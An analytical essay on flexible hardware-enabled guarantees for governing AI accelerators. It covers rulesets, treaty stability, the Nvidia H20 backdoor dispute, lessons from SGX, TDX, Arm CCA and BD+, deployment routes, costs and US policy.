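The signers could also permanently approve particular programs, such as an AI model together with its safeguards or a widely used scientific simulation. Chips could then run those programs at any scale, even under the baseline ruleset. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the signers approved the most popular models, most chips that serve AI customers could operate without a license. Only owners who wanted to develop new models or do other general computing would need one.

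Permanently approving a model is risky because people may not discover what it can do until long after its release. If users found a way around an approved model's safeguards, the signers couldn't withdraw the approval. Permanently approving a weather simulation is much safer because its possible uses are narrower. A state also shouldn't be able to grant these approvals by itself, because it could then exempt its own work from the common rules.

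#### Commitments that owners make

Owners who make binding commitments choose the rules themselves, so they don't have to worry about what future signers might add. A mistake in the ruleset also lasts only until the commitment expires.

Two states that distrust each other could commit their chips in stages. Suppose each has 100,000 accelerators and they take turns committing 10,000. If one state stops, the other has restricted at most 10,000 more chips than its rival, rather than the 100,000 it would have risked if it had committed them all at once. Each commitment could also last one year and be renewed when six months remain. A state that planned to leave the agreement would then give its rival at least six months' warning by not renewing.

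A government can still order companies in its territory to commit their chips, so a commitment that is voluntary for a state may not be voluntary for the company. But the compulsion comes from the law, which the company may be able to challenge in court, and the chip doesn't give foreign governments any power over the company.

#### Verification without forced updates

Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to follow the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is to use the chips only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to leave out any mechanism for forcing updates. The owner chooses which claims to prove and can refuse an improper request. This design doesn't need a formal definition of "phoning home", because a new ruleset can't require anything of an owner who doesn't install it.

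Voluntary updates can also support a one-way policy, which *International Security Applications* calls a ratchet. The first ruleset bans almost all large-scale computing, and later ones add exceptions. Owners install each update because it gives them more freedom, and they can ignore any that takes freedom away. This avoids having to write a program that can judge which of two rulesets is more permissive.

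In the paper's scenario, governments use a ratchet after a serious AI incident, starting with data centers that only run approved models. A ratchet would be a poor choice if rules had to become stricter as evidence of danger emerged. More efficient training methods could make even permitted workloads dangerous, and owners wouldn't have to accept a lower limit. The signers also couldn't force anyone to fix a gap in the first ruleset.

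### Surveillance and sovereignty

Owners may object that chips which can prove what they have done will make governments ask for more proof. Petrie and colleagues reply that determined governments can already watch AI companies, for example by allowing only licensed cloud providers to buy powerful chips and requiring them to monitor their customers. They are right, but flexHEGs could make mass surveillance more efficient, as the 2024 interim report concedes, and surveillance that is efficient and hard to deceive is likely to be more common. Restricting the mechanism to data-center chips, as both reports recommend, keeps it off personal devices but doesn't protect people whose data those centers process.

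States have a different objection, that they couldn't leave an enforced ruleset quickly. A state that changed its mind would have to obtain new chips without the mechanism, which could take many years if it had no advanced chip factories. This difficulty of leaving is attractive to weaker states, because it would hold powerful ones to their promises.

A binding ruleset could also fail on one side only. Suppose one state finds a flaw that frees all of its own chips, and then uses its veto to block the update that would fix or relax the rules. Its rivals would remain bound. *International Security Applications* uses a simple model to examine whether states would risk breaking an agreement. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and winning an AI race has a value of *W*. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the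 chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if it doesn't, breaking the agreement pays when:

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* > 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, breaking the agreement pays if *p* is above about 0.74. Under a verification agreement, rivals can respond as soon as they detect a violation, which keeps *p* close to one half. Under an enforced ruleset, they would first have to find a way to free their own chips, so *p* could be higher. If it rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the value of breaking the agreement would go from 0.81 to 1.08, and the agreement would no longer be stable. (The paper gives 1/*W* as the level of *d* above which breaking the agreement never pays, but its own formula gives 1 − 1/*W*, which is one-third here instead of two-thirds.)

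The result is sensitive to *W*, the value of winning, which nobody can measure. If *W* is 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold for *p* falls to 0.56, and even a verification agreement could be unstable. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. The model is stronger evidence that one-sided failure favors verification than that either kind of agreement would last.

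Verification agreements leave all the chips unrestricted, so if an agreement collapses, every state can immediately use them for work it had promised to avoid. Enforced rules would also be safer if a few hours of violations could give a state a decisive advantage, although the paper described this as implausible in 2025.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Remote shutdown became a diplomatic issue on July 31, 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for "tracking and location" features in exported chips. It also said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown"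 technology was already mature. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors that allow remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). It then argued against the American proposals too. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It objects to controls that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, and lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that depend on Nvidia chips.

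Nvidia's other main argument, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* summarizes it, was that software features users control are preferable to permanent weaknesses in hardware. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. Nvidia was trying to resume sales in China, so it had a commercial reason to reject such features, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

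Despite the denials, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025).

#### Which objections apply to an open design

An open design with several signers addresses the complaint about secrecy better than Nvidia could. Outsiders can't check a proprietary chip thoroughly, so Nvidia could offer little more than assurances. With a published design, Chinese inspectors could check sampled chips against it, although they would still have to trust the chips they didn't sample.

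The objection about consent applies more to some uses of the chips than to others. Verification without forced updates is close to the user-controlled features that Nvidia prefers, and a binding commitment requires the owner's consent at the start. An enforced ruleset is public, but an owner who disagrees with a new rule must accept it or lose the use of the chip.

Remote shutdown remains possible in any design that requires a license for general use. Petrie and colleagues call such a license "effectively a remote off-switch". Publishing the design would reveal the switch but not remove it, and a Chinese veto over new rules wouldn't stop other states from withholding licenses. China would be safe from a foreign shutdown if its own signature were enough to license a chip, but it could then keep its chips on old rules. A baseline ruleset would preserve small-scale work, but probably not a large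 commercial service.

Some states might want this power over one another. *International Security Applications* includes, among its options for preserving the balance of power, an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. A state that was falling behind could use the threat to demand slower AI development or a share of the technology. This might be acceptable if every major power had the same ability, but the threat would extend to medical and transport systems unless the rules exempted them.

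Nvidia's warning about permanent flaws applies in full to the fixed core and to any baseline ruleset, because adding signers doesn't remove a bug.

China's objection is strongest where a single foreign government controls the licenses. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path towards an international system, starting partly with US export controls. The United States could require security features in the chips it allows to be exported. If those features included licensing and only the United States could sign the licenses, China would face the remote shutdown that its regulator described, even if the entire design were public.

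## What existing systems with the same division show

Nobody has deployed a flexHEG, but several other security systems already combine fixed hardware with replaceable rules. Komodo is a research prototype from 2017. Intel's SGX and TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protect a customer's work on a computer that someone else operates. BD+ was meant to stop people from copying films on Blu-ray discs. The table compares them on four questions:

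| System | Fixed part | Who can change the rest | What failed | Did an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo | Protected memory, a secret for signed reports, random numbers | Left open | Nobody deployed it | Untested |
| Intel SGX | Processor circuits and, on older chips, Intel's control over which programs start | Intel; on newer chips the machine's owner controls what starts | Several security flaws; resistance to Intel's control | Some flaws, yes; the change of control needed newer chips |
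| Intel TDX | A special processor mode and memory encryption | Intel | Five flaws found in 2025; a physical attack in 2026 | Yes for the five flaws |
| Arm CCA | A hardware check on every memory access | Normally the companies that build the machines | Bugs in a prototype | Arm's developers used the findings to improve the firmware before chips were available |
| BD+ | A simple virtual computer in every player | Film companies, through code on new discs | Repeated defeats from 2007 | Only for new discs, and only for a time |

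### Komodo

Intel's SGX lets a program run in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the computer's operating system can't read or alter. Intel put the rules for managing enclaves into the processor's own instructions. *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) argued that SGX therefore improved too slowly. In October 2014, Intel specified a second version that let enclaves change their memory while running, but three years later it still hadn't announced a processor with that feature.

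Ferraiuolo and colleagues thought the hardware needed to provide only four things: memory that other software can't reach, separate protected modes for the monitor and the enclaves, a root of trust for signed reports, and random numbers. Komodo puts everything else into a small program called a monitor, which records which block of memory belongs to which enclave and rejects any request that would break the rules. The monitor is Anderson's reference monitor, written as software that an update can replace.

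The monitor has 2,710 lines of code and 18,655 lines of proof, according to Ferraiuolo and colleagues. That is about 7 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for the seL4 kernel. Specifying, writing and proving the monitor took about two person-years, not counting a hash function that the team took from earlier work.

About six person-months of that total were spent adding memory features like those in the second version of SGX, including three person-weeks updating the security proofs. If such work can be divided evenly, two people could finish an update of this size within the three-month interval that Petrie and colleagues suggested for AI chips. The comparison with Intel is not entirely fair, because Intel had to manufacture a product and keep it compatible with existing software.

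Komodo also shows that short code can still be unsafe. The team's first version, which was unverified and about 950 lines long, contained critical security bugs. The team describes two, one of which arose because nobody had considered a request that named the same block of memory twice. Two bugs in about 950 lines is roughly 20 times the rate of one per 10,000 lines used earlier to illustrate the value of a small core. A finished product should do better than a first version, but the programmers were experts and found the bugs only when they tried to specify the code exactly.

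Running the verified version revealed more bugs, all in parts that the proof assumed to be correct or didn't fully specify. One was in the tool that wrote out the final instructions. Verifiers of an AI chip's core would have to examine such tools as closely as the core itself.

Komodo is therefore good evidence about the effort of changing proven rules, but it has no record against real attackers. The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, a hobbyist's computer without the necessary memory protection, and the team acknowledged that it provided no practical security. It ran enclaves on only one processor core. It also relied on the start-up software to load the right monitor, so it didn't address who should be allowed to replace the monitor. According to Microsoft's *Project Komodo*, nobody maintains the code any more.

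### Intel SGX and control over what may start

SGX originally had something close to an operating license. In normal use, an enclave could start only if Intel had put its signer on an allow list, which required a commercial agreement. Intel later introduced Flexible Launch Control, which lets the platform's owner decide instead, as Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* explains. The approver could then be a cloud provider, a hosting company or any other business that manages the hardware.

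This change didn't reach older processors without the feature, which still depend on Intel's list, as Scott explained in an answer on Intel's community forum. He said Intel dropped the list mainly because open-source developers had never liked it. Those developers had some leverage, because the SGX driver they were preparing for Linux would not work on processors locked to Intel's key.

On Linux, the control then almost disappeared. The Fedora Project, which publishes a version of Linux, explains that the system changes the allow list to match whatever enclave it is loading. Anyone can therefore sign an enclave, although the computer's administrator can still restrict who loads one.

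SGX remained useful for verification. An enclave's secret keys can be derived partly from the signer's identity, much as DICE derives keys from the firmware's hash, so an enclave that someone else has rebuilt and signed can't impersonate the original. A customer who checks the enclave's identity doesn't need Intel to have approved it. A flexHEG used only for verification could likewise let its owner run software the manufacturer hasn't approved, but one that enforces rules could not, because it has to restrain the owner.

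AI companies may have even more leverage over chipmakers than Linux developers had over Intel. If the signers of an AI chip's policy can transfer control, large customers will have a reason to press for control over their own chips. Requiring a fixed minimum number of signatures would at least prevent the signers from handing control to a single company.

#### How fixed the processor really was

SGX was easier to repair than Komodo's argument might suggest. Ferraiuolo and colleagues cite researchers who concluded that SGX's instructions run entirely in microcode, a layer of code inside the processor that Intel can update. In August 2025, Intel released microcode updates for high-severity vulnerabilities in Xeon 6 processors that use SGX or TDX (Intel, 2025). Intel classed the problem as a hardware issue, but customers didn't need new processors.

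That is good for a cloud customer, but it would be a problem for rival states that share control of a chip. Suppose five of seven states must sign any change to an AI chip's policy, while the manufacturer can change the processor's microcode with one signature. If microcode can affect the signature check or the gate on the data path, the manufacturer can override all seven states. A designer has to find every such path and either remove it or require five of the seven states to sign for its use.

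A repair also depends on the manufacturer continuing to support the chip. In April 2026, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher who claimed to have found a key that protects SGX's device secrets on Gemini Lake processors. Some of the affected products were past their normal support period.

Intel plans to drop SGX from its server processors after the Diamond Rapids generation and focus on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s. An agreement on AI chips would need a similar commitment to long-term support, preferably one that didn't depend on a single company's product plans.

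### Intel TDX

TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. The processor provides a special mode and encrypts the memory, while a replaceable program called the TDX module manages the protected machines. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how a first loader checks and starts a second one, which installs or updates the module. Intel supplies both loaders and the module, and is their only signer.

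Google and Intel reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module together in 2025. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. One let the software that runs the cloud server take over a protected machine completely, and the other four could leak the module's confidential memory. Intel fixed all five with new versions of the module. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

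Of the five systems, TDX provides the best evidence that the division works, because a software update alone fixed a flaw that defeated the product's whole purpose. In 2022, the designers of Arm's competing system had criticized TDX for relying on complex, unverified code that was hard to update. The complexity was a problem, but Intel managed to update the module.

The same flexibility allowed the module to grow. Version 1.5 has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0, mainly to support moving running machines between servers and letting one protected machine contain others. The addition is about 13 times the size of Komodo's monitor. About 8,000 of the new lines define data and tables, but the rest still include a great deal of new logic to check.

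The signers of an AI chip's policy could create the same problem by adding a rule for every new loophole. Giving the guarantee processor little program memory would force them to keep the policy small, but it could leave no room for a necessary repair. It might be better to require a proof that each update preserves the most important properties. The signers could check the proof before approving the update.

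After Intel fixes a flaw in TDX, it can have the signed reports show that older versions are less secure, so a cloud company updates its servers to keep its customers. A company or state that trains models on its own chips may have no customers to keep, so TDX doesn't show how to make such owners install an update.

The hardware has changed more slowly than the module. Intel's August 2026 specification for the processor is the third version since September 2020, while the module's specification was revised in both May and November 2026. A designer would hope for this pattern, although the latest version of the processor specification was a full rewrite.

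A new module can't fix every flaw beneath it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that someone with physical access could forge TDX's signed reports. The processor's memory encryption can't distinguish current data from old data, and a software update probably can't add that ability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats a related physical attack as outside what Intel's products are meant to resist. The designer of an AI chip couldn't exclude such attacks, because the chip's owner always has physical access.

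### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

In processors that use Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the hardware checks every memory access against a table that assigns each small block of memory to one of four "worlds". Programs in the ordinary world can't read memory that belongs to a protected virtual machine. Replaceable firmware controls this mechanism. One part switches the processor between worlds and updates the table, and another, the Realm Management Monitor, protects the virtual machines from one another and from the cloud operator.

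The monitor is small because it leaves most of the work to the operator's untrusted software. That software still sets how much memory each machine gets and when the machine runs, while the monitor only checks that each request is safe. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied a prototype in which the monitor had about 3,500 lines of code and the essential parts of the switching firmware had another 800.

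AI chips could use the same approach. An owner's ordinary software could schedule jobs, combine logs and prepare declarations of the work, while the guarantee processor checked the results. The trusted program would then be much smaller than one that did all these tasks itself.

#### What the proof covers

Li and colleagues proved that the firmware keeps each virtual machine's data private and unaltered. The models, specifications and proofs total about 20,600 lines, but a reader has to trust only about 200 of them to understand the security claim. Those 200 lines describe an ideal computer in which every virtual machine has its own private memory and registers (small stores for the numbers a processor is using), and list the few ways a virtual machine may share data with the outside. The proof shows that the real firmware is as safe as this ideal computer. It also covers several processor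 cores running at once, which Komodo's proof did not.

The work exposed several serious bugs in the prototype. One could leak private data to the operator's software, and another could let that software change what a protected machine read from its own memory. Arm's developers confirmed the findings and used them to improve the firmware. No hardware with CCA was available at the time, so nobody had to repair these bugs on customers' machines.

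The proof does not cover some start-up code, the cryptographic library, or attackers with physical access. It also covers only the 2022 prototype, so later changes need their own checks. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) describes how Arm engineers generate these checks from a machine-readable specification. The engineers were gradually adding the checks to the system that tests each code change. The tools check each loop only up to a set number of repetitions, so they can miss some errors that a full proof would rule out.

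The project was still active in April 2026, when Trusted Firmware published new documentation (*Realm Management Monitor*, 2026). States could borrow its method by publishing a specification for their policy software in the same form. Each state could then run the checks on its own computers before signing an update.

#### Why AI policy is harder to specify

Arm's proof works because people can specify exactly what the firmware must enforce: nobody else may read or alter a protected machine's data except through the listed channels. The firmware doesn't need to detect whether that machine is training a model or predicting the weather.

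An AI chip's policy may have to determine whether several jobs belong to one training run, or whether reinforcement learning counts as training. Nobody has a 200-line definition that settles these questions. Arm's method would suit the signature check, the encryption between chips and the rule for combining operation counts. A proof could show that workload-recognition software never crashes or reads forbidden memory, but not that it classifies every workload correctly.

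The performance results are encouraging but hard to apply to AI chips. Li and colleagues estimated that protection slowed most applications by less than 8 percent, and the worst by 18 percent. They used existing hardware that imitated some of the overhead, and none of the tests ran on an AI accelerator. *RealmEye* (2026) points out that AI work increasingly relies on accelerators that CCA doesn't cover by itself.

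### BD+ and an adversary who owns the device

SGX, TDX and CCA protect a customer from the operator of a machine, but BD+ had to restrain the machine's owner, which makes it the closest match to a flexHEG in this respect. Film companies wanted people to watch a disc but not copy it. Cryptography Research, an American security company, designed BD+ so that film companies could change their defenses without replacing everyone's player.

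Every licensed player contained the same virtual machine, a simple simulated processor that could run a program from the disc. It had 59 instructions and 4 megabytes of memory. Its connections to the rest of the player were more complicated, and they let the disc's program check the player's keys, look for tampering and sometimes run code to fix a weakness in the player.

Parts of the film were deliberately damaged, and the program supplied the data to restore them only after its checks had passed. Owners therefore had to let the new program run to watch a new film. This addressed the problem of owners refusing updates, because each update came with a film they wanted to watch.

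AI developers could do something similar by releasing an encrypted model that runs only under a recent policy. But this would not affect an owner who trains models from scratch and so doesn't need anyone else's.

#### The updates and defeats

Richard Doherty, a technology analyst, predicted that BD+ would take ten years to crack. In November 2007, a software company called SlySoft announced that its customers could copy BD+ discs. Newer security code closed that gap, but in March 2008 SlySoft released a version that removed the protection from every title published so far. The contest then continued:

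| New security code | Defeat | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Later in 2008 | Several months |
| Early November 2008 | 29 December 2008 | About eight weeks |
| 13 February 2009 | 19 March 2009 for some films; all films by October at the latest | About five weeks for some, less than eight months for the rest |

Hobbyists on an internet forum also worked out how the virtual machine operated, although its specification was officially available only to licensed manufacturers. By November 2008, they could play early BD+ discs with open-source software. A second program could handle every BD+ disc by October 2009, and four more companies sold such software in 2010. In December 2013, VideoLAN, an open-source media project, published a library for decrypting BD+ discs.

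The updates repeatedly forced attackers to start again, but they couldn't protect discs already sold, because a disc keeps the program that came with it. A film company may still find a few weeks of protection worth paying for if many people buy a film soon after its release.

#### How far the comparison goes

A few weeks of protection would be much less useful on an AI chip than on a film. Suppose the signers replace the policy every 90 days, and an owner defeats each version after 34 days, as SlySoft did for some films in 2009. The owner then has 56 days of unrestricted use before the next version arrives. If a training run takes longer than that, the owner can save the partly trained model and continue after defeating the next version. More frequent updates would therefore slow the run but might not stop it.

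The new policy can't undo a finished run, just as new BD+ code couldn't protect an old disc. If the rule is meant to prevent a single dangerous model, the signers have to find a weakness before the owner has time to use it. If it is meant to slow a rival or make violations expensive, repeated repairs can help even when each one eventually fails.

AI chips have one large advantage over BD+, which is that imitating the guarantee processor on another computer doesn't provide an accelerator's computing power. BD+'s fixed part could run as software on an ordinary computer, so once people understood it well enough, they could imitate it and recover the film without a licensed player. The owner of an AI chip still has to get past the gate on the real chip, and a good casing makes that harder. A secret key inside the chip can also prevent an imitation from signing reports that other devices will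 accept.

BD+ is therefore weak evidence that a well-protected hardware core will fail, but better evidence that secrecy won't protect its policy for long. The signers should assume that an owner can study every update and test ways around it before the signers learn of the problem. A small company and some hobbyists defeated BD+. A state could assign hundreds of specialists and many AI agents to the same work, and would have no reason to announce its success.

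## Routes, costs and progress towards installed chips

The companies behind BD+ could put its virtual machine in every licensed Blu-ray player because they began before most people owned a player. AI data centers already contain millions of accelerators with no guarantee processor. Governing AI chips therefore requires changing future chips, adding something to existing ones, or using the hardware that existing chips already contain.

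### Four ways to modify an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes, which differ in security, in what the policy software can observe and in how long they take. The routes also differ in whether they add a new fixed core or reuse one the manufacturer built for its own purposes.

| Route | Fixed core | What the policy software can read | How an owner could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
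| Integrated hardware, on the accelerator's die or circuit board | New, built for governance | Potentially everything on the chip | Attack the silicon |
| Retrofitted hardware, added to existing servers | New, but inside the added device | Traffic, memory or power, depending on where it connects | Disconnect it or feed it false readings |
| Modified firmware on existing chips | Borrowed from the accelerator | Potentially everything on the chip | Attack the signature check on a bench |
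| Software on the host, the ordinary processor that manages the accelerator | Borrowed, and used only to sign records | The code and data that the host loads | Run different software |

Integrated hardware is the most secure route, because signals that stay on the die are hard to alter. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the core in a separate block of the chip with a published design, so that outsiders can audit it. The manufacturer would have to do much of the work and repeat it for each type of accelerator.

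A retrofitted device needs less help from the manufacturer. It could also cover the accelerators of countries that can't buy Nvidia's newest chips, which an international agreement would have to include. Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network controller, where an interlock could control traffic between servers. They also consider two less disruptive places:

- Each tray of an NVL72 has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. A device in one of them might be able to read the accelerators' memory. However, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing this in 2025, so an owner would have had to choose between the two protections.
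- Many servers have a plug-in management module that already measures power use. It is easy to replace and hardly affects performance. But traffic between accelerators doesn't pass through it, so it can't hold that traffic back, and an owner could more easily feed it false data.

The added device can have a complete fixed core, with its own boot code and a quorum of signers. But the accelerator was designed to work without the device, so it restrains the owner only if a casing or the accelerator's own firmware stops the owner from removing it.

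Modified firmware has the opposite problem. It would run on the small processors that handle internal tasks in Nvidia GPUs. Each GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 of these, and some have access to everything on the chip. But the firmware would still depend on the manufacturer's fixed core. As with Intel's microcode, the manufacturer could override a quorum of states with a single signature, and no update could make the boot code require the states' signatures as well.

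Software on the host is the easiest route for outsiders. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were working on it in 2025. In EQTY Lab's approach, secret keys in the host and the accelerator sign a record of the software the machine starts with. A temporary key then signs any code or data the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. This can show how a developer trained a particular model, but it can't stop the developer from training another one without the software.

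Firmware and host software together could provide a weak form of enforcement. The firmware would require an operating license, which the regulator would renew only after auditors received satisfactory records. This might work on chips that customers already own, but anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could still override it.

### How long each route takes

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for integrated hardware has two parts. Manufacturers might need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs. The older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development:

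1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between about August 2030 and October 2034. The design time is the rougher estimate, because Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules. According to some sources, a major architecture change takes three years, which would narrow the range to between August 2032 and October 2033.

Older chips would still work after that date. For the second part of the estimate, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If this continued and every new chip had the core, chips without it would make up about 11 percent of the total after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9. But apart from any that had failed, the older chips could still do as much computing together as when the new chips came out, so a rule against training runs above 10^26 operations would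 be as easy to break on them as before. If growth slowed, they would also stay competitive for longer.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might still use that hardware for AI development years later. Integrated hardware could not have displaced older chips by 2027, since even the shortest estimate was the end of 2028. A retrofit or firmware update had a better chance of meeting the target. Petrie and Aarne thought it could reach data centers in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

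| Milestone | Work started April 2025 | Work started December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy retrofit or firmware update deployed | April 2027 to April 2029 | December 2028 to December 2030 |
| All leading new accelerators have an integrated core | April 2026 to April 2029 | December 2027 to December 2030 |
| Integrated cores have displaced older chips | End of 2028 to early 2033 | August 2030 to October 2034 |

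A project that started now would almost certainly miss the 2027 target. The retrofit also doesn't look much faster than the first integrated chips, but its estimate includes years of research by outsiders, which the integrated estimate seems to leave out. Petrie and Aarne expect that if integration turned out to be hard, everyone would have to wait for the accelerator designers anyway.

AI could now shorten the design work and the proofs, but it can do much less to reduce the time a factory takes to make a chip or the years before a data center replaces one.

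### What the development would cost

Petrie and Aarne propose a research program costing $10 million to $100 million, which outsiders could run without waiting for an accelerator company. It has four projects:

| Project | Result | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing accelerators | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | A study of existing network controllers | 2–4 |
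| | An open-source processor design | 10–40 |
| Compute graph | A language for describing workloads and a way to check the descriptions | About 20 |
| | Tools that translate an accelerator's instructions into that language | About 4 |
| Automated checks | Software for basic rules, such as operation limits | 4 |
| | Software for harder rules, such as whether a developer ran safety tests properly | 10 or more |
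| Total | | About 52 to 92 or more |

At $250,000 per person-year, a figure chosen for illustration, the labor would cost $13 million to $23 million. The low end of the proposed budget therefore looks too low. The high end would leave most of the money for manufacturing test chips, paying people to attack them, and combining the four results into one system, a step the person-year estimate doesn't include.

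The fixed core is a fairly small part of this work. It falls within the first two projects, and OpenTitan or Caliptra could supply much of it. The software for describing and judging workloads accounts for 38 person-years, or 41 to 73 percent of the total, and would need more work whenever AI methods changed.

The program would also produce a device for verification rather than enforcement. Petrie and Aarne give tamper response a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their models. A government that wanted to use chips to restrict their owners would have to fund more than these four projects or wait for companies to develop tamper response.

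Owners of data centers would care more about the added cost of each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an increase of 1 to 2 percent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent if there were high-level support. On a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. A $100 million research program adds only $100 per accelerator if the cost is spread over a million of them. The casing, the encryption engines and any loss of reliability are therefore more likely than the research to raise the cost beyond what is acceptable.

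### Who would want to buy it

Petrie and colleagues expect demand to come from US export controls and from customers who want to protect their models and data. Customer demand has already led to confidential computing, and in 2025 Amazon was working on network controllers that would encrypt all traffic between its servers. An early flexHEG could combine the two, with one controller acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, also argues that verification would help AI spread, because chips could produce reliable evidence about how companies develop and use it.

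Commercial demand alone will probably produce only the verification half of the design. A bank might pay more for a cloud service that can prove it kept the bank's data private. But buyers have little apparent reason to pay more for a chip that might refuse to run their own work, so demand for the enforcement half would have to come from governments.

The first devices might rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security. Petrie and colleagues suggest a makeshift tamper response in which a server disables itself by erasing its boot ROM. But memory that a device can erase isn't read-only, so the designer would have to make sure nobody could use the same mechanism to write new start-up code.

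Control of the chips would be harder to change later. In this scenario, the devices start as commercial products or export-control measures, and rival states agree to rely on them only after AI becomes more alarming. By then, the chips would contain keys chosen by one company or one government. Control could pass to a group of states only if the core's list of signers can be changed, and those changes need restrictions so that control can't pass to just anyone. Before selling the first chip, the manufacturer therefore has to decide how the list can change, even if no treaty is expected.

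### What has been built so far

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* aimed for "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. It rated the components on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). The components then ranged from 2 to 6, and the goal was to bring them all to at least 7, the level at which a prototype works in its real setting.

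A grant round of about $4.1 million followed, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. In its *Application Announcement*, the fund had asked for prototypes within 12 months and planned to award the grants by December 2024, which would have matched the memo's schedule.

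At the same $250,000 per person-year, $4.1 million pays for about 16 person-years, or roughly a fifth to a third of what Petrie and Aarne's program needs. The fund also invited paper designs and projects that challenged the whole idea, so not all of the money was for building things.

About a third of the money went to two projects at the company Earendil. Longterm Wiki lists $778,000 for the Security Layers Project (*General support of Security Layers Project*) and $564,000 for the Standards Infrastructure Project (*General support of Standards Infrastructure Project*). The site marks both entries as needing attention, so the figures may change.

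In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues announced that work was already under way on the proof of concept for under $5,000 per unit. Its hardware and software were to be fully open source so that other researchers could improve them. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned an existing flexHEG prototype, possibly part of the same project, that measures an accelerator's power use externally in fine detail. Measuring power tests whether a separate device can learn something about the accelerator's work, but it doesn't test a gate on the data path or a casing that can resist tampering by the chip's owner.

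Two months later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described flexHEGs as "conceptual" hardware. Some components have advanced since then. Several teams tested ways to recognize AI work from power readings in 2026, and OpenTitan and Caliptra continued to develop roots of trust that a guarantee processor could use. But no one seems to have publicly demonstrated a guarantee processor that checks a quorum's signatures, runs replaceable policy and can stop a data-center accelerator.

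Someone could have built a complete prototype without disclosing it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally requires grant recipients to publish their designs, so a finished prototype would probably have attracted attention, but the fund makes exceptions for tamper-evident parts that secrecy might protect. Judging by the public evidence, the field had a measuring device by the memo's deadline but was still well short of the complete system.

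### What governments and Nvidia require

None of the main American measures up to December 2026 requires a fixed core with updatable policy. Most concern where chips are, which is much easier to verify than what they compute.

#### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 came closest to creating demand for better hardware. It extended export controls to more chips and to some AI models. From 2026, approved companies that ran controlled models in a middle tier of countries would have had to protect those models so well that even an employee with physical access couldn't steal them.

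Petrie and colleagues suggested building on these rules by requiring chips to prove their location, encrypt models and respond to tampering, in case another government seized the chips. Fortune reported that President Trump then decided to cancel the framework, so the 2026 requirements never took effect. Those requirements would have protected models from theft, and a chip could have met them without accepting rules from a group of states.

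Some of the other recommendations don't depend on export controls. The US government could add tamper protection to FedRAMP, its security standard for cloud services, or require it in the chips it buys for sensitive work. But Petrie and colleagues point out that no suitable standard existed for tamper protection on AI chips, so someone would have to write one first.

#### The Chip Security Act

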